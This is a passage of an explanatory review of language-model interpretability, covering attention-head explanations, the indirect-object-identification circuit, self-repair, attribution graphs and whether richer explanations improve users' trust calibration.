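# Explaining language model behaviour beyond single components, and whether richer explanations improve trust calibration

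## What counts as an explanation, and what is calibrated trust?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes which piece of text is likely to come next. Systems such as ChatGPT and Claude build their answers by repeating that step, often hundreds of times per reply. Engineers design the training procedure, but they do not write the rules the network learns. Those rules are encoded in billions of numbers that the procedure adjusts automatically, so nobody can simply look up the reason for an answer. Researchers in the field of interpretability try to work out that reason. In this field, an explanation is an account of why a model produced one output rather than another.

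People want explanations of model behaviour for different purposes. A researcher wants to know how the network works, while a doctor or programmer who has just received an answer wants to know whether to believe it. Much of the literature treats these aims as closely related. For example, *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) reviews methods of explanation with the stated goal of fostering trust in the models. But an explanation could describe the model with complete accuracy and still leave its reader no better at spotting wrong answers. Whether fuller explanations help with that is an empirical question, and asking it properly requires defining some terms.

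### How a transformer produces a token

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and keeps one vector for every position in the text. This vector, called the residual stream, is a running sum. At each layer, two kinds of parts compute results from the current sum and add their results to it.

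Attention heads move information from earlier token positions to the current one. At every position, a head computes three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current position's query with the keys at the positions it can draw on and turns the match scores into weights that add up to one. It then mixes the values according to these weights and adds the result to the current position's sum. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process each position separately. An MLP layer expands the vector into a wider space, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and compresses the result back to the original size. The entries in the wider space are called neurons. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), attention usually routes and combines information across positions, while MLP layers often transform it or retrieve facts.

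Take the prompt "The capital of France is". One attention head might copy information about France to the last position, and an MLP layer there might add something that points towards Paris. (The case is invented, and real models spread such work over many parts.) After the last layer, L, the sum at the final position is

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left( a_\ell + m_\ell \right)$$

where h₀ is the vector the model started from, and a and m are what the attention heads and the MLP layer added at each layer. The model multiplies this sum by a final matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A further function turns them into probabilities, and the system then either takes the most probable token or, as *Failure by Interference* (2025) also describes, draws one at random in proportion. The new token joins the text and the whole procedure runs again.

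The equation leaves out some rescaling steps, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls its version schematic. The equation still captures the property that most interpretability work depends on, which is that the parts add their results to a common sum. This lets researchers ask what each part contributed. The contributions are not independent, though, because later parts compute theirs from what the earlier ones left in the stream.

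### Components, features and circuits

A component is a built-in part of the network, such as an attention head, a neuron or an MLP layer. Components are easy to locate but often hard to describe, because a single neuron may respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore also look for features, which are patterns in the activations (the numbers the model computes internally while it processes an input) that represent something describable, such as the colour blue. They usually find features by training a second network to break the activations down into such patterns. Barez and colleagues want a feature's activation to predict the concept and also to influence what the model does. A pattern that meets both criteria may still be only one of several ways the model represents that concept.

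A circuit is a subset of a model's components or features, with the connections between them, that supposedly carries out some behaviour. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) defines it as a sparse part of the full graph of information flow inside the model. Some circuits are meant to explain how the model handles a type of task across many prompts, and others to explain its decision on a single prompt.

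Researchers test such a claim by intervening in the model's computation. In activation patching, they replace an activation from one run with the matching activation from another. For example, they might store the output of one attention head while the model processes "The capital of Italy is", then substitute it for that head's output while the model processes "The capital of France is". If the logit for Rome goes up, that head carries information about the country. In ablation, they remove a component's contribution, for example by setting it to zero or to its average value, and measure what changes.

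Researchers use the two kinds of intervention to test whether a circuit is necessary for a behaviour and whether it is sufficient to produce that behaviour alone. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit is rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically accounts for 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour. Redundancy is part of the problem, because if two routes through the network lead to "Paris", removing one may change very little.

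### Faithful, plausible, richer

An explanation can misdescribe a model and still convince people. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its output, from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. Both terms come from earlier work. The paper's example is a system with an add-on text generator that learns to justify decisions by imitating human explanations. The generator will get good at producing text that people find convincing, but nothing in its training ties that text to the computation behind the decision. The paper argues that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when someone's legal position depends on it.

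Language models make this worse because they produce fluent justifications very easily. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) suggests that training on human ratings may work against faithful self-explanation. This is a conjecture, but the incentive is clear, since raters who cannot see the model's computation can still judge whether an explanation reads well.

Researchers can record all of a model's activations, but they can't fully read its reasons from them, and they have no answer key to check an explanation against. They therefore measure faithfulness through proxies, so "faithful" in a research paper usually means that an explanation passed a particular test. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that different proxies rest on different assumptions and that their results vary across tasks and models.

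The word "richer" is similarly ambiguous. A richer explanation may cover more of the computation, for example by including the MLP layers as well as the attention heads, or by accounting for 80% of a behaviour where an earlier one accounted for 40%. Or it may be one from which the reader learns more. An explanation can be rich in one sense without being rich in the other. A graph with thousands of features and connections covers a great deal of the computation, but most people learn nothing from it until someone prunes it and labels its parts. Readers can learn plenty from a well-written paragraph that the model generates about its own answer, even though the paragraph may cover none of the computation.

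In their scheme for evaluating explanations, Barez and colleagues treat completeness and human interpretability as separate dimensions. One of their measures of human interpretability is how much better people predict the model's behaviour with an explanation than without it. This is a sensible test of understanding, but predicting a model's answer is different from judging whether it is right. Suppose an explanation shows that a model answers questions about capitals with the country's largest city. A reader can then predict that the model will say "Sydney" for Australia, but can't tell that this is wrong without knowing something about Australia.

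### Trust and reliance

Research on how far people should trust machines long predates language models. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that later work still draws on, opens with examples of both too much trust and too little. Pilots failed to intervene while the autopilot crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. By contrast, some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

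Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is a behaviour, what the person does with the agent's output. Trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it. An operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on, or may distrust it but use it anyway because they are too busy to do the job another way.

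In the simplest case, a user either accepts or rejects a language model's answer. Overreliance is accepting a wrong answer, and underreliance is rejecting a correct one. A user who rejects every answer never overrelies, so a study that measures only overreliance will make blanket suspicion look good. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experimental papers and found that 13 measured overreliance but only 8 measured underreliance.

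Studies also count these failures differently. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) looks only at cases where the user's first decision differed from the AI's, and measures how often the user then switched. This restriction is useful because someone who already knows the answer will accept correct outputs and reject wrong ones without an explanation, so plain acceptance rates overstate how much the explanation helped. But because studies use different measures, an overreliance rate of 30% in one may not mean the same as 30% in another.

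Trust calibration is the match between how far a person trusts an output and how likely that output is to be correct. A person's trust can match on average even if they cannot tell which answers are correct. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) makes this point about a model's confidence scores. A model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.6 and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its scores cannot separate right answers from wrong ones. The ability to separate them is called discrimination. For a human user, it is the acceptance rate for correct outputs minus the acceptance rate for wrong ones, which equals 100% minus the underreliance rate minus the overreliance rate.

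### One hundred answers

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 70 correct and 30 wrong. A user who has heard that the model is right about 70% of the time accepts 70% of its answers at random. On average, the user accepts 49 of the correct answers and 21 of the wrong ones. The user's acceptance rate matches the model's accuracy, but discrimination is zero because the user accepts correct and wrong answers at the same 70% rate.

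Another user looks at each answer and accepts 63 of the 70 correct ones (90%) and 9 of the 30 wrong ones (30%). This user accepts 72 answers, almost the same total, but their acceptance rate is 60 percentage points higher for correct answers than for wrong ones.

| User | Correct answers accepted (of 70) | Wrong answers accepted (of 30) | Discrimination | Mistaken decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
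| Accepts 70% at random | 49 | 21 | 0 points | 42 |
| Accepts everything | 70 | 30 | 0 points | 30 |
| Judges case by case | 63 | 9 | 60 points | 16 |
| Judges case by case, then becomes more trusting | 70 | 21 | 30 points | 21 |

The last column adds wrong answers accepted to correct answers rejected. Accepting answers at random, at a rate equal to the accuracy, produces more of these errors than accepting every answer. Matching average acceptance to accuracy is therefore neither a good strategy nor evidence of good judgement.

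Now suppose the case-by-case user sees a persuasive explanation next to every answer and becomes more trusting. They now accept all 70 correct answers and 21 of the wrong ones. They will probably report more trust in the model, even though their discrimination has fallen by half and they make more mistaken decisions. If the explanations had been informative, the same user might have accepted 69 correct answers and 5 wrong ones, and might also have reported more trust.

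Reported trust can rise whether users' judgement gets better or worse. Whether the rise brings average trust closer to the model's accuracy depends on where trust started. If a model is right 70% of the time, a user whose trust rises from 50% to 70% becomes better calibrated on average, while one whose trust rises from 70% to 90% becomes overconfident. We also can't tell from a single rating which answers the user came to trust more. Raees and Papangelis draw a similar conclusion from the experimental literature, noting that people can express high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them.

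Behavioural measures have a related weakness. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) points out that researchers measure trust calibration and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, for example by counting how often users follow the AI. Such a count would differ by only two answers between the random user and the case-by-case user.

### What has to hold for an explanation to help

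A richer explanation can make someone a better judge of a model's answers only if it is faithful, it contains information about whether the answer is correct, and the reader understands it and acts on it.

Faithfulness matters because an explanation that describes some other process is not a reliable guide to how the model reached its answer. A made-up justification may well still help a reader catch an error if it quotes a document the reader can check. But the help comes from the document, and a link to it alone might work as well.

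Calibrated trust requires information about whether an answer is correct, which a faithful explanation may not provide. A model that always names the largest city when asked for a capital will be right about France and wrong about Australia, and a faithful trace of the two answers could look much the same. Yona and colleagues conjecture that the model's internal states often don't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones either. In those cases, even a complete explanation of the internals couldn't reveal which answers are correct. In the studies they review, confidence signals separate correct from incorrect factual answers with scores of roughly 0.70 to 0.85, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In their simulation at 0.71, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct answers. Their evidence concerns factual questions answered without search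 tools, and a mistake in a long calculation might leave a clearer trace.

Understanding depends on the reader as much as on the explanation. Barez and colleagues warn that an explanation clear to interpretability researchers may be unclear to experts in the subject of the question, and vice versa. The two senses of "richer" can conflict here, because each extra feature in a graph adds coverage but also gives the reader more to read.

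People who understand an explanation may still act on the wrong part of it. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of human teams answering questions with AI help, found that the features of explanations that predicted a correct answer differed from the ones people trusted. People may also understand an explanation fully but accept every answer because checking takes longer than the answer is worth. They then accept wrong answers as often as right ones, so they discriminate by zero points.

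## How much does an explanation built from attention heads leave out?

Many explanations of language models start with attention heads because heads are easy to display. A program can shade each word by how much a head attends to it, and the shading often falls on words that a person would have picked. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) recount how researchers first treated these pictures as explanations, then began removing heads to see what changed. Removing heads gave much better evidence of what they do, but it also showed that a list of important heads can miss a lot.

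### The dispute over attention weights

The dispute began with recurrent networks, an older design that reads text word by word, with a single attention layer added. Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of which words matter, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

Neither held reliably. On film reviews, the rank correlation between the attention weights and a gradient measure (how strongly the output reacts to a small change in each word) averaged 0.37, where 1 means perfect agreement. On telling hockey posts from baseball posts, it was only about 0.1. For each text, Jain and Wallace then searched for the weights that differed most from the network's own while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01, and they often found very different ones. In one negative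 review, the network put most of its weight on "waste", but putting it on "was" instead produced essentially the same prediction.

They suspected that the vector at the position of "waste" may already contain information from many other words by the time the attention layer acts, so a high weight there doesn't show that the word itself mattered. Transformers also mix information across positions, at every layer, so the same concern applies to them, although these experiments did not test it.

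Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that the search could choose any attention weights for each text. In a real network, trained components compute the weights, and nobody had shown that one network could produce all those alternatives. So they trained a network to imitate the original's predictions while keeping its attention as different as possible. It succeeded, though its weights could not differ as much from the original's as the search had suggested.

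They also passed the weights to a simpler network that saw each word without its neighbours. On diagnosing diabetes from hospital notes, this network scored 0.75 out of 1 with the original weights, 0.50 with the imitator's, and 0.40 with equal weights. The original weights therefore held real information about which words were useful. (On a similar task about anaemia, the imitator's weights did just as well.)

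Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention is explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible or a faithful explanation. Their criticism of the search is fair, but their own experiment supports a narrower claim that two networks can make nearly the same predictions with quite different attention, so the weights alone can't establish why a network made a prediction. That result may not extend beyond classification, since *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the same training method failed to produce different attention on question answering and inference tasks.

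### The Mary and John circuit

An attention weight shows where a head reads from, but not what it copies or whether later parts of the model use it. Researchers have to intervene on the model to find that out. The best-known example is *Interpretability in the Wild* by Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), which studies how GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, handles prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". The task is called indirect object identification (IOI) because Mary is the indirect object.

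The measure is the logit difference, the logit for Mary minus the logit for John. Over 100,000 such prompts it averaged 3.56, and the model gave the right name the higher logit in 99.3% of them.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They replaced one head's output with its output on a similar sentence containing three unrelated names, and let the change reach a chosen destination only by direct routes. They first used the logits as the destination, to identify the heads that write the answer. They then looked for the heads that influence those heads, and so on. They found 26 heads in seven classes.

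| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Record, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | At the second "John", find the first one and signal a repeat |
| Induction heads | 4 | Signal the repeat by another route, using the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Pass the signal to the last position and steer the name movers away from "John", the subject (S) |
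| Name mover heads | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Push down the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Help to supply the name if the name movers are missing |

The circuit finds the names, discards the one that appears twice and outputs the other. If the model works this way, a second mention of Mary should cause errors. Wang and colleagues confirmed this prediction by inserting sentences such as "Mary had a good day". The model then preferred John in 23% of cases, compared with only 0.4% when the inserted sentence mentioned John instead. They concede that someone could have thought of this trick without the circuit. Still, a user could act on this kind of knowledge, because they would know when to be suspicious of the model's output.

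Wang and colleagues tested the circuit as a whole by ablating every head outside it, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences with unrelated names. The model kept 87% of its logit difference. They left all the MLP layers running, so the 87% measures how well the model does without the other heads, not how much of the behaviour the circuit explains. When they removed every MLP layer after the first, the logit difference fell to −1.1, which means the model preferred the wrong name, John.

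### Backup heads and self-repair

Wang and colleagues also removed the three name movers from the full model. The logit difference fell by only 5%, even though these heads write the answer, because other heads made up the loss. The eight with the largest effect are the backup name movers in the table. Researchers call it self-repair when the rest of the model responds to an ablation in a way that partly restores the output.

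Because a small drop after an ablation may only mean that something else took over, Wang and colleagues added a test of completeness. If F is the average logit difference, M the full model, C the circuit and K some set of heads in the circuit, then

$$\text{incompleteness} = \left| F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K) \right|$$

The test is to remove the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, then compare how the two behave. If the model has a backup that the circuit lacks, the model will keep working while the circuit fails. The circuit passed when the removed heads were chosen at random or made up a whole class. But a search for the worst sets found a gap of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit therefore left out something that mattered, even though it had 26 heads, including eight backups.

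*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows why backup heads are hard to find. In its version of the experiment, removing the three name movers reduced a logit difference of 2.57 by 0.28. Removing the eight backups as well caused a reduction 1.9 times the sum of the heads' separate effects. The paper proves that a perfectly dormant backup can score the same as an irrelevant head on any measure that examines one component at a time in the intact model. Gong, Lu and colleagues instead measure each head's ablation effect twice, with the name movers present and with them removed, and rank heads by how much the effect grows. This ranking identified the known backups far better than the best intact-model score did (0.94 against 0.67, where 0.5 is chance), but to use it, a researcher must already know which heads to remove first.

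Self-repair also occurs outside this task. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single heads on ordinary training text in models of several families and sizes. They found self-repair throughout, but it was partial and noisy, and on some prompts it more than made up for the lost effect. Part of it came from the model's final rescaling step, which can amplify what remains after a head is removed.

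Self-repair can even happen inside one attention head. *GIM* (Edin, Csordás and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. Suppose a head puts weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on three positions that hold the values 1, 1 and 0. Its output is 1. If we block the first position, the weights must still add up to 1, so the second position gets all the weight and the output is still 1. The same happens if we block only the second. The output changes only if we block both, so a researcher who tests one position at a time would conclude that neither matters.

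Researchers disagree about what backups are doing before anyone removes anything. The word "backup" suggests a part that waits until it is needed. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue instead that most such components are counterweights, which push against the main signal all the time, so weakening that signal automatically weakens the push. They varied the strength of the signal, λ, from its normal value (1) through neutral (0) to its opposite (−1), and measured each later component's contribution to the answer:

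$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Here *own* is the part of a component's contribution that does not depend on the main signal, and γ is how strongly the component responds to that signal. γ is negative for a counterweight, whose contribution falls as the signal rises. The response of a component that switched on only in an emergency would stay flat and then jump, but the measured responses were mostly straight lines. On the IOI task, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed a straight line, and all seven were counterweights.

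An explanation of an ordinary answer can fairly leave out backups if they are dormant, but not if they are counterweights, because counterweights already affect the answer. The evidence suggests that many components are counterweights, though perhaps not all. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports signs of both in another model, Pythia-410M. As ten heads were removed one at a time, the suppression of copied tokens almost disappeared while the backup response grew.

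### Six heads and a sentence

Mahale (2026), in *Causally Grounded Mechanistic Interpretability for LLMs with Faithful Natural-Language Explanations*, tried to explain the IOI circuit in sentences based on a short list of attention heads, and to score the faithfulness of those sentences. The study, part of a master's thesis, uses 50 prompts made from 25 pairs of names and two templates. GPT-2 Small got all 50 right.

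Mahale first made a corrupted version of each prompt by swapping the names, which took the average logit difference (LD) from 3.36 to −3.53. Activation patching then gave each head a score for how much of the gap it closed:

$$\text{Effect}_h = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupt}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupt}}}$$

The top head, L9H9 (layer 9, head 9, counting from zero), scored 17.4%, which corresponds to moving the logit difference from −3.53 to about −2.33. The top six heads were the three name movers, two S-inhibition heads and one backup (Mahale labels one of the name movers as a second backup). Their scores add up to 61.4%, which Mahale reports as the share of the logit difference they account for.

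Next come two measures adapted from ERASER, a benchmark that applied them to words in a text. Sufficiency asks whether the cited heads account for the prediction, and comprehensiveness asks whether removing them destroys it:

$$\text{Sufficiency} = \frac{\sum_{h \in \text{cited}} \text{Contrib}_h}{LD_{\text{clean}}} \qquad \text{Comprehensiveness} = 1 - \frac{LD_{\text{ablated}}}{LD_{\text{clean}}}$$

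The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is low if either is low. Mahale compared the six heads with six random heads and with heads chosen by how concentrated their attention was.

| Heads cited | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahale's six | 100.0% | 22.0% | 36.0% |
| Six random heads | 46.7% | 28.8% | 35.6% |
| Chosen by attention | 16.7% | 26.6% | 20.6% |

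Mahale concludes that the six heads are sufficient but not necessary, because the model has backups. This conclusion fits what Wang and colleagues found, but the numbers support it much less than they appear to.

The sufficiency score is the biggest problem. Mahale never ran the model with only these six heads. The formula adds up contributions measured separately, which can't show that the six heads could do the task alone. Mahale also doesn't define "Contrib" or reconcile 100% sufficiency with 61.4% coverage. Coverage divides by the full gap of 6.89, while sufficiency divides by the clean score of 3.36. If "Contrib" means the share of the gap each head closed, converted back to logits, the six heads contribute about 4.23, which is 126% of the clean score. A cap at 100% would then explain why all 50 prompts scored exactly 100%, but this reading is a guess.

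They probably couldn't, because the list contains none of the heads that detect the repeated name. When Wang and colleagues removed the three duplicate token heads from their 26-head circuit, its logit difference fell from about 3.1 to 0.6. The sum probably also counts some influence twice, since S-inhibition heads act largely through the name movers.

The comprehensiveness score at least comes from a real ablation, but random heads scored higher than the circuit. Removing them lowered the logit difference by 28.8%, against 22.0% for the circuit. Backup heads may explain part of this, and a random set may include early heads that many later parts depend on. Mahale doesn't say whether "ablated" means set to zero or to an average, and gives no spread for the random baseline, so the difference may not be meaningful. But a test on which the circuit's heads do no better than random ones can't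 confirm that they are the right heads. The circuit's lead of 0.4 points in F1 comes entirely from the sufficiency score.

The finding most relevant to trust is a correlation of 0.009 between the model's confidence and comprehensiveness. Mahale infers that users can't judge the quality of an explanation from the model's confidence. With only 50 prompts, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.27 to 0.29, so the study rules out a strong relationship but not a modest one. The model also made no mistakes on these prompts, so the result doesn't show whether explanations help people notice mistakes. Other prompts could have provided mistakes to study. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 Small got only 79.7% right on a different set of IOI prompts.

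Mahale also had a language model write the explanations, which scored 99% for quality, compared with 60% for those from a fixed template. No human judged them. Explanations got equal credit for naming heads, giving attention percentages, stating the prediction, naming the indirect object and naming the subject. When the answer is right, the prediction and the indirect object are the same word. The template scored lower because it left out the percentages and the subject's name, both of which could have been included by adding two blanks.

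One of the generated explanations begins "GPT-2 predicts 'Mary' because L9H9 attends to Mary with 66.5% attention". Patching showed that L9H9 matters, which a raw attention map can't show, but the reason given is still an attention weight. The explanation doesn't mention the repeated "John", which is why the head attends to Mary, or that the model would probably still predict "Mary" without L9H9.

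Fluent text about this circuit deserves extra caution because the circuit is famous. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 lists the circuit's "canonical heads" but wrongly credits the work to Anthropic. Wang and colleagues were at Redwood Research and Berkeley. Mahale's language model received measured data, but a good description of a well-known circuit may still come more from published papers than from measurements.

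### Why the omissions go beyond a few missing heads

Adding more heads to an explanation does not necessarily improve it. One head outside the six, L10H10, was a top contributor in 82% of Mahale's low-scoring cases, yet adding it lowered F1 from 36.0% to 34.4%. Redundancy makes results like this hard to interpret. Kadem and Zheng point out that sufficiency and comprehensiveness both become ambiguous when the effect of removing one head depends on which others are present.

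Many heads also do more than one thing. The induction heads in the IOI circuit are named for continuing repeated sequences, but on IOI prompts their output mainly indicates where the first "John" is. Most of the name movers, negative name movers and backups also affect the next-token prediction on repeated strings of random tokens. A label such as "name mover" describes what a head does on one type of prompt, and someone who takes it as a general description will make wrong predictions on other prompts.

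An explanation built from attention heads also leaves out the rest of the model, including the MLP layers. Wang and colleagues found that removing any single MLP layer after the first did little harm, so a researcher who tested them one at a time could have dismissed layers that the model needs as a group. In other tasks, the MLP layers may contain the most important parts. Ahmad and colleagues asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether simple factual statements were true. In each model, one or two MLP neurons accounted for 53–57% of the margin between the right verdict and the wrong one.

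At the other extreme, the work may be spread across so many heads that no short list captures it. Mahale found prompts on which many heads made moderate contributions and no small group dominated. Kadem and Zheng describe an earlier study that removed each of the 144 heads of BERT, another transformer, one at a time. Most of these removals made little difference, but that doesn't show that most of the heads could be removed together.

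These results don't show what percentage head-only explanations omit. Mahale's six heads might do most of the copying in a normal run and still be replaceable, so the 22% figure doesn't mean that 78% is missing. Better evidence against head-only explanations comes from the MLP experiments and from the failure of 26 carefully chosen heads to pass the hardest completeness test. Those two findings are a good reason to trace the whole model, as attribution graphs try to do, although a fuller trace may still be only one of several circuits that pass the same tests.

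Attention heads are still useful for showing where information moves, but how much this helps a reader depends on what the explanation says about it. If the extra mention of Mary leads the model to answer "John", an explanation in Mahale's style might say that L9H9 attended mostly to John. That would sound as convincing as the explanation of the correct answer. A reader who knew that the model detects the repeated name would at least have a reason to check the prompt.

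## Can tracing features through the whole model give a fuller account?

Circuit tracing starts with the MLP layers, which explanations based on attention heads leave out. Researchers break these layers into parts that people can describe, then build an attribution graph, which maps how the parts influenced one another from input to output on a single prompt.

Researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, published the best-known version of this approach in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses it to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from October 2024. The method's attribution graphs cover more of the computation than a list of attention heads does, but they still have large gaps, and attention is one of the largest.

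### Replacing neurons with features

Neurons are awkward nodes for such a map because each may respond to several unrelated concepts. One proposed reason is superposition, in which a model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons and each neuron helps represent many concepts. Attention heads and whole MLP layers are even less specific.

Researchers therefore usually use features instead. They train the network that finds them to draw on a very large set but keep only a few active at any moment, and they call such features sparse. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes the activations at one place in the model and rebuilds the same activations out of features. This shows what information is present there, but not how an MLP layer turned its input into its output. A transcoder is trained on that step instead. It receives the input of an MLP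 layer and learns to predict the layer's output. In the notation of Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, a transcoder computes

$$z = \sigma\left(W_{\text{enc}}\, h + b_{\text{enc}}\right) \qquad \hat{m} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here h is the input to the MLP layer, z is the list of feature activations (much longer than h), and m̂ is the predicted output. The function σ typically sets every value below a threshold to zero. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines which inputs activate it, and a decoder vector, which determines what it then adds to the output. Training penalises prediction error and feature activity, which pushes the transcoder to describe each input with few features.

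A concept often persists through many layers, so separate transcoders learn much the same feature again and again. Ameisen and colleagues therefore used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Its features read from the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

$$\hat{m}_{\ell'} = \sum_{\ell \le \ell'} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell \to \ell'}\, z_\ell + b_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'}$$

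Their largest CLT for Haiku had 30 million features, of which an average of 235 were active per token.

Letting features write to several layers makes the graphs much shorter. On a prompt asking for Copenhagen's country, separate transcoders produced a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) collapsed into features at the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read but may be less true to the model. In the longer graph, Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other from layer to layer. If the original model does that too, the CLT graph does not show it.

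### Making the model linear for one prompt

Replacing all the MLP outputs with the CLT's predictions gives a replacement model. In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues reported that with their largest CLT for an 18-layer research model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's in about 50% of cases. They tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the match rate on ordinary text may well be higher. But a replacement that disagrees with the original this often can't be relied on to explain any particular answer.

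They therefore build a local replacement model, which is valid for only one prompt. At each layer and position, they add an error term equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the CLT's prediction. They also fix the attention weights and rescaling factors at their values from the original run. The steps between one feature and the next then involve only addition and multiplication by constants, so the influence of one feature on another is linear.

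The local replacement model matches the original model's output exactly, but only because error terms add back whatever the features missed. An exact match is therefore not evidence that the features account for the output. Ameisen and colleagues compare the approach to approximating a function near a single point. The approximation matches the function at that point but diverges from it elsewhere.

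Because the influences are linear, the edge from a source s to a target t has a simple formula:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

The source's activation is a, and w is the effective linear weight, meaning how much the target's input would change for each unit of the source's activation. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, write out this weight for ordinary transcoders:

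$$w_{s \to t} = d_s^{\top}\, J_{s \to t}\, e_t$$

The vector d is the source's decoder vector, e is the target's encoder vector, and the matrix J describes how a change at the source affects the target when the model's nonlinear steps are frozen. J adds up the effects along all routes through the residual stream and the attention heads. For a CLT, the formula also sums over every layer the source writes to before the target.

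In an invented example, a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and an effective weight of 0.5 on a "say Austin" feature, so the edge between them is 2. If a "say a capital" feature contributes 1.2 and an error term contributes −0.7, the total input to "say Austin" is 2.5. This is above the feature's threshold of 1, so it switches on. A researcher can see exactly how much each source contributed, but the error term has no description and no edges leading into it.

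### Pruning, grouping and checking the graph

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so researchers prune the graph. They first measure each node's influence on the output along every path, direct or indirect. Let N be the table of edge strengths, ignoring signs and scaled so that the edges into each node add up to one. N then holds the one-step influences, N² the two-step influences and so on, and the total is

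$$B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \cdots = (I - N)^{-1} - I$$

The pruning algorithm keeps the nodes and edges that most influence the output. Ameisen and colleagues give figures for a prompt that asks for an acronym. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from nodes still in the graph, rather than from error terms or pruned nodes.

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness score |
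|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

A patient reader could work through a 27-node graph, but it leaves out much more than a 236-node graph.

People then label the features by reading texts that activate them, and merge those with similar roles into groups called supernodes. In another acronym prompt, about a "National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts. Only the word's first letter mattered for the acronym, so the researchers treated the three as one. The simplified diagrams in the two papers show only the groups the researchers found most noteworthy. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the behaviour these diagrams account for, because the diagrams omit necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features for "this is a maths problem".

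At this stage the graph is only a hypothesis about the original model, because it describes the replacement model. To test it, the researchers suppress or amplify a group of features in the original model and check whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts. They keep the attention patterns fixed during the test and typically choose the layers where the change has the largest effect. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the intervention method guarantees some agreement, because direct effects on features before the last altered layer must match the graph. They therefore treat changes in the original model's output as the most important evidence.

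### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have reached this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, or it might have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

Lindsey and colleagues found both routes in the graph. "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, and features for the word "capital" activated "say a capital" features. The "Texas" and "say a capital" features then led to "say Austin". The graph also had direct edges from "Dallas" to "Austin".

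They first suppressed each group in the original model. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged. The model then named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital" instead, the model gave answers that were not capitals.

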